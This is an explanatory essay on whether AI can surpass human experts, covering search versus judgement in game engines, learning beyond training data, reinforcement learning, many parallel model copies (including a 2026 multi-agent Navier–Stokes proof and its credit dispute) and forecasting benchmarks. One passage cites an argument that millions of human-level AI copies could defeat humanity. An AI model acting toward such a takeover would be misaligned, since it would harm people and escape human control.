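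Whether better judgement or more search would add more strength depends on how much the engine already searches. For the best chess engines, better judgement would probably add more, since three years of software improvements helped as much as a computer up to sixteen times faster, and each doubling of speed adds less than the last. More search would help more when a program has decent judgement but has searched very little. KataGo's network gained over 1,700 points from searching its first 512 positions, and no improvement to the network itself is likely to add that much so easily.

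### Why the result depends on an exact simulator

A chess program can compute exactly which position follows each move, and at the end of a game the rules give the true result. A program planning a business negotiation would have to predict how the other side will reply. If each prediction were right 90% of the time, ten in a row would all be right about 35% of the time (0.9^10). Searching more plans doesn't make the predictions more accurate. It can lead to a worse choice, because a program that picks the best-looking of a million plans will tend to pick one that its model overrates.

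Go programs have this weakness even though they simulate every move correctly. According to *Adversarial Policies*, the encirclement trick let a human expert beat KataGo and another strong program, Leela Zero, even when the programs searched 100,000 positions per move. The sequence of moves that would have revealed the danger was too long for them to find in time.

Training also depends on the simulator. AlphaZero could learn from 44 million games because a computer can simulate games quickly and score each one correctly. A company can't try out millions of mergers, and a drug trial may take years to produce one result. Formal proofs are closer to chess because a computer can check every step, so a program can make many attempts and discard the failures. But doubling the number of attempts may not help as much as it does in a board game.

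## How can a system trained on human work exceed the people it learned from?

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in text that people wrote. Many people conclude that it can never be better than its sources, because a model that predicted perfectly would reproduce human mistakes along with human knowledge. On this view, more computing power would only make the model imitate people more closely.

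If a model answers each question by imitating a randomly chosen expert from those it learned from, its average score can't be higher than the best expert's, because it is the average of all the experts' scores. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Transcendence*, but they also show that a model can exceed the best expert if it chooses its answers differently.

### Averaging out mistakes

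A language model assigns a probability to everything that could come next, and a setting called temperature controls how it chooses. At temperature 1, it picks each option as often as the probabilities imply. Close to temperature 0, it nearly always picks the most probable one. Suppose 40% of players find the right move in a chess position, and the other 60% split evenly among six blunders. A model that has learned these frequencies plays the right move 40% of the time at temperature 1. Close to temperature 0, it plays the right move almost every time, even though most of the players got it wrong.

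Zhang and colleagues tested this with small models that learned chess from online games. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300, and a third up to 1,500. The models read the moves as text and were not given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model played 300 games against weakened versions of Stockfish.

At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models both had ratings of about 1,500. This put the first nearly 500 points above the best players it had learned from, which gives it an expected score of roughly 95% against them. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature improved the chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one blunder, and different players blunder in different ways.

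The third model did not exceed its sources. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training games had too little variety, since the players in that dataset chose more similar moves in common positions. They think a player rated 1,000 plays like a 1,500 player who makes random slips, but that random slips alone don't explain the gap between 1,500 and 2,000. A simpler possible explanation is that all three models were small and played without seeing a board, so a rating of about 1,500 may have been the best any of them could reach.

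Averaging only removes mistakes that people make independently. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if they all learned from the same faulty textbook, the majority will be wrong whenever the textbook is, no matter how many of its readers are asked. Professional Go players shared mistaken ideas about the opening before 2016, so a model that averaged their games would have kept those ideas. Zhang and colleagues describe their result as "just denoising of errors" rather than evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond human experts.

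### Finding the right expert

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a model can surpass its sources. They invented a world of fictional people and places, so that no model could already know the facts, and generated training text from simulated experts who each knew some of those facts.

The first way the model exceeded the experts it learned from was by averaging their answers. When 100 experts each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly. About 20 experts gave the true answer to a typical question, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones, so the true answer was usually the most common.

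A model can also learn to follow whoever knows the subject. This works even when everyone else shares the same misconception, as long as people write mostly about what they know. In simulations, some of the experts knew just 1% of the facts, but with enough experts the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. Real text only partly meets this condition. Lawyers write most of the detailed commentary on contract law, but people with no medical training write a great deal about diets.

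The third way is to combine facts from different experts into an answer that none of them knew. One expert might know which company a person works for, and another might know which city the company is in. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on both kinds of fact and on 80,000 worked examples in which a single expert knew both facts. On new questions that required facts from two experts, the model was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. Accuracy rose to over 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate step before answering.

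The model recalled the separate facts almost perfectly but often failed to combine two of them. It was a small model, though early tests suggested that larger ones would do only slightly better. Abreu and colleagues also leave out what they call skill discovery, in which a model learns to do something that nobody in its training data could do.

### What breadth adds to a team of specialists

In 1986, Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist, made a medical discovery by combining published articles. He was interested in Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers and toes lose much of their blood supply in the cold. As *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* explains, he noticed reports that patients' blood tended to be thick and their platelets clumped easily. Separate research had found that an acid in fish oil reduces both problems, so Swanson proposed that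 fish oil might help these patients.

Swanson called this kind of finding "undiscovered public knowledge" (Bekhuis, 2006, *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*). He later linked magnesium deficiency to migraine in the same way, and clinical researchers have since confirmed much of his work. Swanson was not a physician. He read two sets of articles that the specialists were not reading together, so he didn't need to understand blood better than they did.

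Choosing which connection to pursue is harder than it looks in hindsight. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that listed everything connected to Raynaud's through a shared intermediate topic. When it ranked the list by number of shared connections, fish oil came 1,025th, so a researcher working down the list would have tested about a thousand other ideas first. Magnesium came 166th on the list for migraine. Broad knowledge can produce the candidates, but choosing among them still takes good judgement or cheap tests.

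A team of specialists would have to find such connections by talking to each other, and a thousand people, each from a different field, form 499,500 pairs. If every pair met for an hour, each person would spend 999 hours in meetings, or about half a working year. There are also about 166 million groups of three. Nobody holds all these meetings because most would produce nothing, but a system that knows all thousand fields doesn't need them to find the connections.

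The team's one advantage is that its members make different mistakes and can correct each other, whereas a single model's errors affect everything it has learned.

Breadth of knowledge probably helped when people used AI to solve historical ciphers in the autumn of 2026. Solving one can require skill in code-breaking, familiarity with old handwriting and an earlier form of a language, and enough history to recognise the names of generals and towns. Carter Church, an AI engineer, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a single prompt and an image of a coded letter that one of Napoleon's marshals received in 1809. The model solved it in six hours, according to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*.

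The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that Church needed to know "very little" about code-breaking or the period. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people had used AI to crack most of them since mid-September. The rest may stay unsolved for years because there is less relevant material to work from.

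These results are weaker evidence that AI can surpass experts than the age of the ciphers suggests. Church says that AI mostly brings persistence. The traditional methods work but take a lot of labour, and many of the ciphers remained unsolved because historians had more important things to do. Persistence doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, though. A writer at Vals AI spent months trying to get leading models to solve an important cipher, and Claude Fable 5.1 was the first to produce a verified solution. The newer model was better in some way, although the writer's instructions may have improved too.

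### Learning from results

Averaging and breadth both recombine what people already know. Reinforcement learning can go further because it doesn't need human examples to copy. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. This requires a verifiable task, meaning one with an easy and reliable check, such as a set of tests for a computer program. In self-play, the opponent's moves create the problems and the rules determine who wins. AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human player this way without studying any human games.

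Formal mathematics works in a similar way. DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand proofs that people had written in a language a computer can check, then generated a hundred million more by working with the checker. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, cite AlphaProof as an early example of learning from experience, which they think will replace learning from human data.

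Silver and Sutton argue that AI companies have used up most of the human data that could still improve a strong model, and that this data doesn't contain new theorems or technologies. They suggest that a model trained to reason like people five thousand years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. People moved past such ideas by making predictions, running experiments and changing their minds, and Silver and Sutton think AI systems will have to do the same. They also claim that imitation alone probably can't produce superhuman ability on many important topics. This is too strong if "superhuman" means better than individual experts, since a model can sometimes beat them by averaging across many people or drawing on broader knowledge. The claim is much more convincing for knowledge that nobody has yet.

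### Does the training teach anything new?

Some researchers doubt that reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then solved more problems when each had dozens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 128 attempts solved about 9% more problems than its trained version.

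If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (1 − 0.99^256). Training that raised the success rate per attempt to 90% would be extremely useful, but the model could already find the solution without it. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training they studied makes good reasoning more likely without adding new kinds of reasoning.

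*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear exception. The researchers invented programming puzzles in a language that no model could have seen, and picked a type that a small model failed in all 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help, because the model had no successes to learn from. The researchers therefore first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more training steps, then suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

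The models could not always apply what they had learned to other problems. In a second set of tasks, trained models handled harder versions and some new combinations of familiar skills, but did badly when the solution required a different kind of idea. *OMEGA* (2025) reports the same weakness in mathematics, where accuracy usually stayed near zero on problems that needed a new strategy. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned to solve chains of three to five linked problems only if they had already seen examples with two linked problems.

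*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains whether the model gets one attempt at a problem or 256, so the pattern that Yue and colleagues found does not always hold. But its method relies on a teacher to guide the model on the hardest problems, and the world's most capable model may not have a teacher that can help.

The dispute is about whether training lets a model do things it couldn't do before, not whether a model can surpass human experts. Before this training, a model might produce a better proof than any mathematician's once in a thousand attempts. Training that made it do so every time would create a superhuman mathematician, even though it would add no new ability in Yue and colleagues' sense. Most of these experiments used small models and modest amounts of training. Larger systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians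 had failed to prove for decades, so a strict cap at human level is no longer believable for verifiable tasks.

### When nobody can check the answer

Many tasks have no automatic check, so companies train models on the opinions of human raters. An expert might compare two pieces of medical advice and choose the better one. Silver and Sutton argue that this usually creates an "impenetrable ceiling", because the model can't discover a strategy that the raters fail to appreciate. If professionals had graded Go openings in 2015, they would probably have marked down some of the moves they now copy from programs.

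The ceiling is still somewhat above the raters' own ability, since recognising good work is often easier than producing it. A reader can tell which of two novels is better without being able to write either. But once raters can no longer tell which work is better, training rewards whatever impresses them.

Silver and Sutton would replace raters' opinions with measured consequences, such as a patient's resting heart rate, a student's exam results or the strength of a new material. The system would then no longer be limited by its raters' judgement, but they accept that waiting for real-world results may slow progress. A measurement can also fail to capture what people want, as when a tutor raises exam results by teaching only what is on the exam. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users' feedback adjust which measurements count, which would help with obvious failures but make the system partly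 dependent on human judgement again.

Several people cited in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* think a lack of real-world data will hold AI back outside fields where answers can be checked. Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, a research centre for AI policy, points out that much expertise exists only in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has run. He expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, collecting the data and learning to use it would take a long time.

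Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, says the company can hire only so many top experts to design the training tasks it builds for AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor offer self-driving cars as a precedent. Like AlphaZero, the cars improved through repeated practice, but the process has taken decades instead of hours because mistakes on the road are dangerous.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues that a model may not need much data from each field. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, so it must be possible to learn far more efficiently than today's AI systems do. In Davidson's view, a system that learned to pick up many different digital skills quickly would have learned how to learn, and might then need only a small amount of real-world data to learn law, medicine or physical work.

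The experiments on transfer give Davidson's view limited support, because trained models did worst when a problem needed a new kind of solution. But they don't refute it, since they tested small models trained on a narrow range of problems, and Davidson has in mind a system trained on a very wide range. The ciphers show that general-purpose models can do well in an obscure field, but a cipher solution is easy to check. Church was confident in his because a wrong key would almost certainly have produced nonsense.

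Davidson's timetable also relies on recursive self-improvement, because he expects AI systems that have automated their own research to find the more efficient learning method quickly. Without such systems, people would have to find it, and we can't infer much about how long that would take from how quickly teenagers learn. Until people find it, AI systems will probably be furthest above experts in programming and mathematics, and much closer to them in work such as running a company, where good feedback can take years to arrive.

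## How much do speed and many copies add?

A company can get more out of a trained model by running it faster or by running many copies at once. Neither improves any single step of the model's thinking. How much they add depends mainly on whether anyone can tell a good answer from a bad one, and on how much of the job is thinking.

### When a checker can pick out the right answer

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

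1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. A reliable checker then finds the successful attempt. For a small success rate p, reaching 95% takes about 3/p attempts, so a model with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt needs about three million. A model ten times as likely to succeed on each attempt needs a tenth as many.

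A checker helps much more if it can also confirm parts of an answer. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. The model will get the whole proof right in about one attempt in a million (0.5^20). If a computer can check each step separately, ten attempts per step, or 200 in total, give a 98% chance of completing the proof. But somebody still has to divide the problem into the right 20 steps, which the checker can't help with.

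The formula is too optimistic when problems differ in difficulty. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues gave a model real software bugs to fix. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts each. If the model had had a 15.9% chance of fixing each bug on every attempt, 250 attempts would have fixed nearly all of them. Its chance must have been close to zero for many of the bugs, so extra attempts on those do little.

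### When nobody can check the answer

Without a checker, the usual approach is to combine many judgements. Suppose each copy's estimate has a random error with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average of n estimates is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

More copies shrink only the second term. If σ is 10 and ρ is 0.5, one copy has a typical error of 10, ten copies together have 7.4, and a million have 7.1. However large n gets, the group is no more accurate than 1/ρ independent judges, or two in this case.

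A small group of varied people can therefore be more accurate than any number of copies, even if each copy is more accurate than each person. If ten people each have a typical error of 10, and their errors have a correlation of 0.1, the average of their estimates has a typical error of 4.4. Averaging copies that each have a typical error of 6 and a correlation of 0.8 can't reduce the error below 5.4, however many there are.

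Nobody has a general figure for ρ, the correlation between the errors of copies of one model, but it is probably high. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of questions, two different models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Copies of a single model have the same training, so they should share even more mistakes. Developers can reduce the overlap by giving copies different documents or instructions, or by mixing models, as some teams of forecasting bots do.

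### One champion against a crowd

Chess offers a rough test of whether many weaker players can match a stronger one. In 1999, Kasparov played a game on a Microsoft website against a team that anyone could join. More than 50,000 people took part, and the team played whichever move got the most votes. Each side had 24 hours per move. Four young experts recommended moves before each vote, and players debated them on a message board. One of the experts, 15-year-old Irina Krush, collected the best analysis from the board and from grandmasters, and voters usually followed her advice.

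Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game. He also admitted to reading the message board. Near the end, Krush's recommendation didn't reach voters in time, and they chose a move that lost quickly, although the position was probably lost anyway.

In 2025, Carlsen played one game against more than 143,000 people on Chess.com, using a version of chess with a shuffled starting position. The World again had a day per move and played the most popular choice, and voters discussed the options in the site's chat. The game was drawn after 32 moves, when the World repeated its checks on Carlsen's king. A year earlier, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand had beaten a crowd of nearly 70,000.

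The crowds played far better than their typical members, partly because voting filters out individual blunders. The 1999 crowd also largely followed a few strong analysts. Some voters used chess engines, openly in 1999 and perhaps secretly in 2025, when the site's rules forbade it. Three games with that much outside help can't show how much having many players helps. They do suggest that a well-organised crowd can play almost as well as a champion, though none of these crowds won.

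In the 1999 crowd, Krush knew much more than most voters, so discussion could spread her knowledge. Copies of one model would lack this advantage because they differ only in luck and in what each has read or tried since starting work.

### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

The best-known attempt to solve a research problem with many copies took place in September 2026 and concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000.

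OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that such a breakdown can happen. The fluid starts at rest, a smooth outside force pushes it, and its energy stays finite. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward, getting longer and thinner as it speeds up. The terms that describe the motion become enormous, but they cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

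The official problem has four versions, and proving any one of them solves it. Versions A and B state that flows always stay smooth. OpenAI proved C and D, which state that a flow can break down when an outside force is allowed. Many mathematicians also wanted to know what happens without a force. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University answered that question in November with heavy use of AI, according to *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026).

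OpenAI used about 10,000 agents, all running on an internal model stronger than GPT-6 Astra. The agents found the proof 88 hours after the first of them started. If all 10,000 had run the whole time, that would be 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 agent-years. The true figure is probably lower, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems during the run. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing and verifying the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

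The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). On average, each agent sent roughly 270 messages, or three an hour, and produced about 48,000 tokens of work for every message it sent. So the agents mostly worked alone and reported occasionally.

People did much of the coordination between agents. OpenAI's researchers gave groups of agents different versions of the problem and encouraged them to try different approaches. The researchers then used Codex, the company's coding agent, to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. Dan Roberts, one of the researchers, compared this to "a bumblebee cross-pollinating across different groups", TechSpot reported.

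The researchers also tried easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to prove that the flow of such a fluid can break down with no outside force. This success persuaded OpenAI to concentrate on Navier–Stokes, and the researchers gave the Euler result to the agents they reassigned to it.

With so many agents, OpenAI could try every problem at once, look for proofs of both smoothness and breakdown, and move agents to whatever looked promising, instead of guessing in advance what would work. But the Euler result, also on a famous open problem, took only about 5,000 agent-hours, less than 1% of the Navier–Stokes total. Model quality clearly mattered a great deal. OpenAI started the effort after a sharp improvement in its new model and switched to a further-trained version partway through.

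OpenAI has not published a run with 1,000 agents, or with 10,000 copies of an older model, so nobody can tell how much of the result came from the number of agents.

Company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to the Axios article *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same prices, the Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million.

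### Who had the idea?

Buckmaster and Alpöge announced that Euler flows can break down under a smooth force about twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement. They used several AI models, including OpenAI's. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, Buckmaster dates the result to 15 August. OpenAI began its own effort on 1 September after hearing a rumour that it later realised was about Buckmaster and Alpöge.

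Buckmaster became suspicious after hearing that OpenAI's proof also used a smooth force, because "almost nobody else I know of was working on it". The pair had also been putting drafts of their work into Codex. Buckmaster says this is not an accusation but has called for an independent investigation.

OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. It says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. It adds that the proofs differ significantly, and that the two Euler results are also different because only the pair's flow has an outside force.

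The general approach came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid who were on neither team. They had spent years building flows that break down, adding one layer of motion after another. Each new layer is smaller and varies more rapidly than the last. As the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains, the existing layers amplify the new one until it dominates the motion, just in time for the next layer. By 2023, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could make a version of the Euler equations break down this way, but only with a rough force, whereas the Clay problem required a smooth one.

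Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* concludes that both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on this work. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's, although its Euler proof did not. *Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades* (Laín-Sanclemente, 2026) lists OpenAI among those who have used the layer method.

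OpenAI's proof may owe less to the Madrid method than the news reports suggest. Lei and Ren (2026) rewrote part of the argument for other mathematicians in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*. They describe a flow that keeps roughly the same shape as it shrinks, with rapid pulses that cancel the remaining error. Laín-Sanclemente treats shape-preserving flows as the main alternative to layers. However, the pulses do resemble the Madrid method's rapidly varying corrections.

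OpenAI's agents could also have got the idea of a smooth force from legitimate sources. Versions C and D of the official problem, which OpenAI had assigned to some of the groups, mention one. The agents could search a stored copy of the internet, where the Madrid papers had been public for years. The rumour explains why OpenAI started when it did, but there is no public evidence that the pair's private drafts played any part.

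The run is strong evidence that many copies of a capable model can finish a difficult line of research within days. It is weaker evidence that they would have started it themselves, because people had already found a promising approach and OpenAI had heard of a recent success.

### How many copies, and how fast?

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated that the developer of the first human-level AI could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. This result follows, for example, if training takes 10^30 calculations and running one copy takes 10^14 per second. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so each copy needs 3.2 × 10^21 calculations a year, and 10^30 calculations would run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky used the estimate to argue that AI systems no cleverer than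 people could still defeat humanity, which is a separate question from how far above expert humans they could get.

Language models now allow an estimate that doesn't rely on guesses about the human brain. Training a model takes about six calculations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token of training text, and generating a token takes about two. The computation used to train a model of any size could therefore generate about three times as many tokens as the model was trained on.

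Leading companies keep their training figures secret, but makers of large open models have reported using 15 to 36 trillion tokens. The computing needed to train a model on 30 trillion tokens would let it generate 90 trillion. The Navier–Stokes agents generated an average of 41 tokens per second each, or about 1.3 billion a year if run continuously. At that rate, 90 trillion tokens is enough for about 70,000 copies to run for a year. If the training took three months, the same computers could run about 280,000 copies at once.

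The number of copies might be only 30,000 to 100,000, because chips work less efficiently when a model writes than when it trains, and agents also have to read. But companies now spend a lot of computing on reinforcement learning, so their computers are larger than the amount of training text implies, which would raise the number. A fair estimate for 2026 is tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand copies. OpenAI had about 10,000 agents working on one problem while it was still training the model.

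At 41 tokens per second, an agent writes about 1,850 words a minute, roughly 12 times the speed of ordinary speech. This is only a rough guide to relative speed, because people may think faster than they talk. Claude took two hours to trace a fault that Anthropic thought would have taken a person two to three days. If those are eight-hour working days, Claude was 8 to 12 times as fast, which is consistent with the estimate from writing speed.

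An agent can also work 168 hours a week instead of 40. With both advantages, it writes about 50 times as much reasoning as a full-time worker who thinks at the speed of speech. A hundred thousand agents would then write as much reasoning as about five million such workers, though much of it may be repetition or dead ends. For comparison, UNESCO counted roughly nine million researchers worldwide in 2018.

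In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected larger numbers, with millions of copies by about 2027, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He could still be right, because companies keep building bigger data centres. Developers can also gain speed by running fewer copies, since a chip that serves fewer at once can usually run each one faster.

### What speed and copies cannot hurry

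The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that the part of a job you can't speed up soon takes most of the time. If that part is a share s of the original time, and everything else goes k times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

With s at 10% and k at 1,000, the speedup is 9.9 times. A ten-year project that includes one year of waiting for experiments would take that year plus about three days. Even infinitely fast thinking would make it only ten times faster.

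In many fields the slow part is much more than 10%. In January 2020, Moderna took two days to settle the design of its COVID-19 vaccine after scientists in China published the virus's genetic sequence. The United States authorised the vaccine in December, after months of manufacturing and trials. An instant design would have saved two days out of eleven months. The chipmaker TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Most of that time went into constructing the factory and installing equipment.

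Better thinking can shrink the slow part, though. A researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them, and a good enough simulation can replace some entirely. DeepMind's AlphaFold program takes minutes to predict a protein structure that used to take months or years of laboratory work to determine. Many copies can also run many experiments at once if they have enough equipment. Amodei takes these limits seriously and still expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, about a tenfold speed-up. In Amdahl's formula, that means a tenth of the work still takes as long as before. That estimate seems optimistic for any treatment whose effects take years to appear.

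Other people's decisions can be just as slow. Lei and Ren needed about 180 pages to explain only part of OpenAI's four-day proof. Regulators, customers and voters also take time to read and decide, however fast the AI is. Organisations could avoid some of these delays by letting AI systems approve each other's work, but they would lose the protection of human review.

Extra copies also help little when each step of a job depends on the result of the one before. A single worker who thinks a thousand times faster can finish such a job much sooner, but a thousand workers at ordinary speed can't.

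### Can a large workforce replace a genius?

Amodei calls a large, fast population of very capable AI systems "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such a population could outperform large teams of experts, and so meet Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence, even if no copy ever had a better idea than a human expert could. History offers some support for this view. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both discovered natural selection, so some great advances probably come once enough capable people work on a subject.

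The opposing view is that no number of average thinkers can match one genius. Quantity is a poor substitute for quality. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 ideas will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million about 4.9. A thousand times as many ideas therefore improve the best one by only about 1.6 standard deviations. A thinker whose average idea was that much better could do as well with 1,000 ideas as the average thinkers could with a million. Extra ideas help more if exceptional ones are more common than a bell curve implies, but someone still has to recognise the best one.

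In chess, more search adds relatively little to the best engines, and it doesn't always help them identify a drawn position. In mathematics, a computer can verify a correct proof however strange it looks, so the case for running many copies is much stronger. In strategy or politics, one copy's brilliant plan may look bad to all the others, and they would vote it down.

The comparison with average thinkers also understates what copying can do. A human genius can work on only one problem at a time, and nobody can copy them. If a developer trains one system with a genius's judgement, it can run tens of thousands of copies the same day.

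## What do forecasting tournaments show?

Forecasting is a useful test of AI because nobody knows the answers yet. A model can't have read the result of an election that is still months away, and making a thousand attempts doesn't help when no checker can pick out the right one. Forecasting also draws on general judgement, since a question about a ceasefire may take some history, economics and a sense of how governments behave under pressure. Forecasts eventually get a score, unlike advice on strategy.

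In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began to collect predictions from political and economic experts and wait to see which came true. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes the specialists as barely better than dart-throwing chimps. Tetlock later found a small group of people who were much better, the superforecasters, and they set the standard that AI has to beat. They may not leave it much room, since Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would never meaningfully outperform trained people at this task. Other observers disagreed about how soon AI would even draw level. In a 2025 podcast the statistician Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen one or two, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

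### Drawing level on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs a continuing test called ForecastBench. Each round has 500 questions about future events. A program generates half of them from data series such as share prices, economic indicators and records of armed conflict. The other half come from forecasting websites and prediction markets, and more often call for judgement about a one-off event.

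Forecasters answer different questions, some much easier than others, so ForecastBench adjusts each Brier score (the squared error of a probability) by subtracting the question's difficulty. On a market question, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price. Suppose the price implies an 80% chance and a forecaster says 90%. If the event happens, the market's squared error is 0.04 and the forecaster's is 0.01, so the adjusted score is −0.03, which is better than the market. If it doesn't happen, the squared errors are 0.64 and 0.81, so the adjusted score is 0.17, which is worse than the market. ForecastBench then adds back the average difficulty so that the results look like ordinary Brier scores.

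The best systems entered in late 2025 were 0.017 points behind the superforecasters, a gap equal to about a year's progress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.117 in October 2024, and a preview of xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.102 a year later, where lower is better. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds extended the trend in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* and projected parity in November 2026, with a 95% range from January 2026 to November 2027.

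Two teams tied for the best AI score with different methods. xAI gave its model web search and a programming tool, had it forecast eight times and averaged the results. Cassi AI, a forecasting company, built a longer process that splits a question into sub-questions, gathers recent news and combines several models. If the result is far from the market price, another model can change it. That last step alone improved Cassi's score by nearly 0.01, more than half the gap to the superforecasters' score.

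AI systems probably reached parity with superforecasters a few months early. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were no longer statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, which means that if its system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. This is compatible with equal accuracy but doesn't prove it. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, and 17 submissions were ahead of them in preliminary results on the data questions.

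The benchmark now reports accuracy on an index that gives 50 to a forecaster who always says 50% and 100 to one who is always certain and right. When Harford wrote in the autumn of 2026, superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and general-purpose models without special preparation a little over 61. A forecaster who gave 68.9% to everything that happened and 31.1% to everything that didn't would also score 68.9. Harford points out that this is closer to the score for always saying 50% than to a perfect score.

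But nobody could reach 100, because much of the error is irreducible. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). If every event in a set had a true chance of 70%, the best possible forecaster would have an average Brier score of 0.21 and an index of 54. The gap between 69 and 100 therefore doesn't measure how much forecasters could improve, and the best ones could be close to the highest achievable score or well below it.

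### A human score from 2024

ForecastBench still compares every AI system with the median forecasts of 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. The newest systems answered none of the same questions, so the comparison depends entirely on the adjustment for question difficulty. The institute says this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it has announced a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

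In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected strongly to the claim of parity. It said the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally argue with each other and revise as news comes in. It cited a randomised trial in which teams consistently did better than individuals. Taking the median of individual forecasts recovers part of that benefit by cancelling some individual mistakes, but it doesn't recover what people learn from arguing.

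Good Judgment also thinks ForecastBench's questions suit machines. For example, whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record counts as a market question, though a forecaster can mostly answer it from climate records. The institute partly agrees, saying that language models may have an advantage on the data questions, where it helps to look up a lot of figures. Decision-makers more often ask about new situations with little data. ForecastBench may well make the AI systems look better than they are, but Good Judgment has a commercial interest in that conclusion and gives no figures for the size of the effect.

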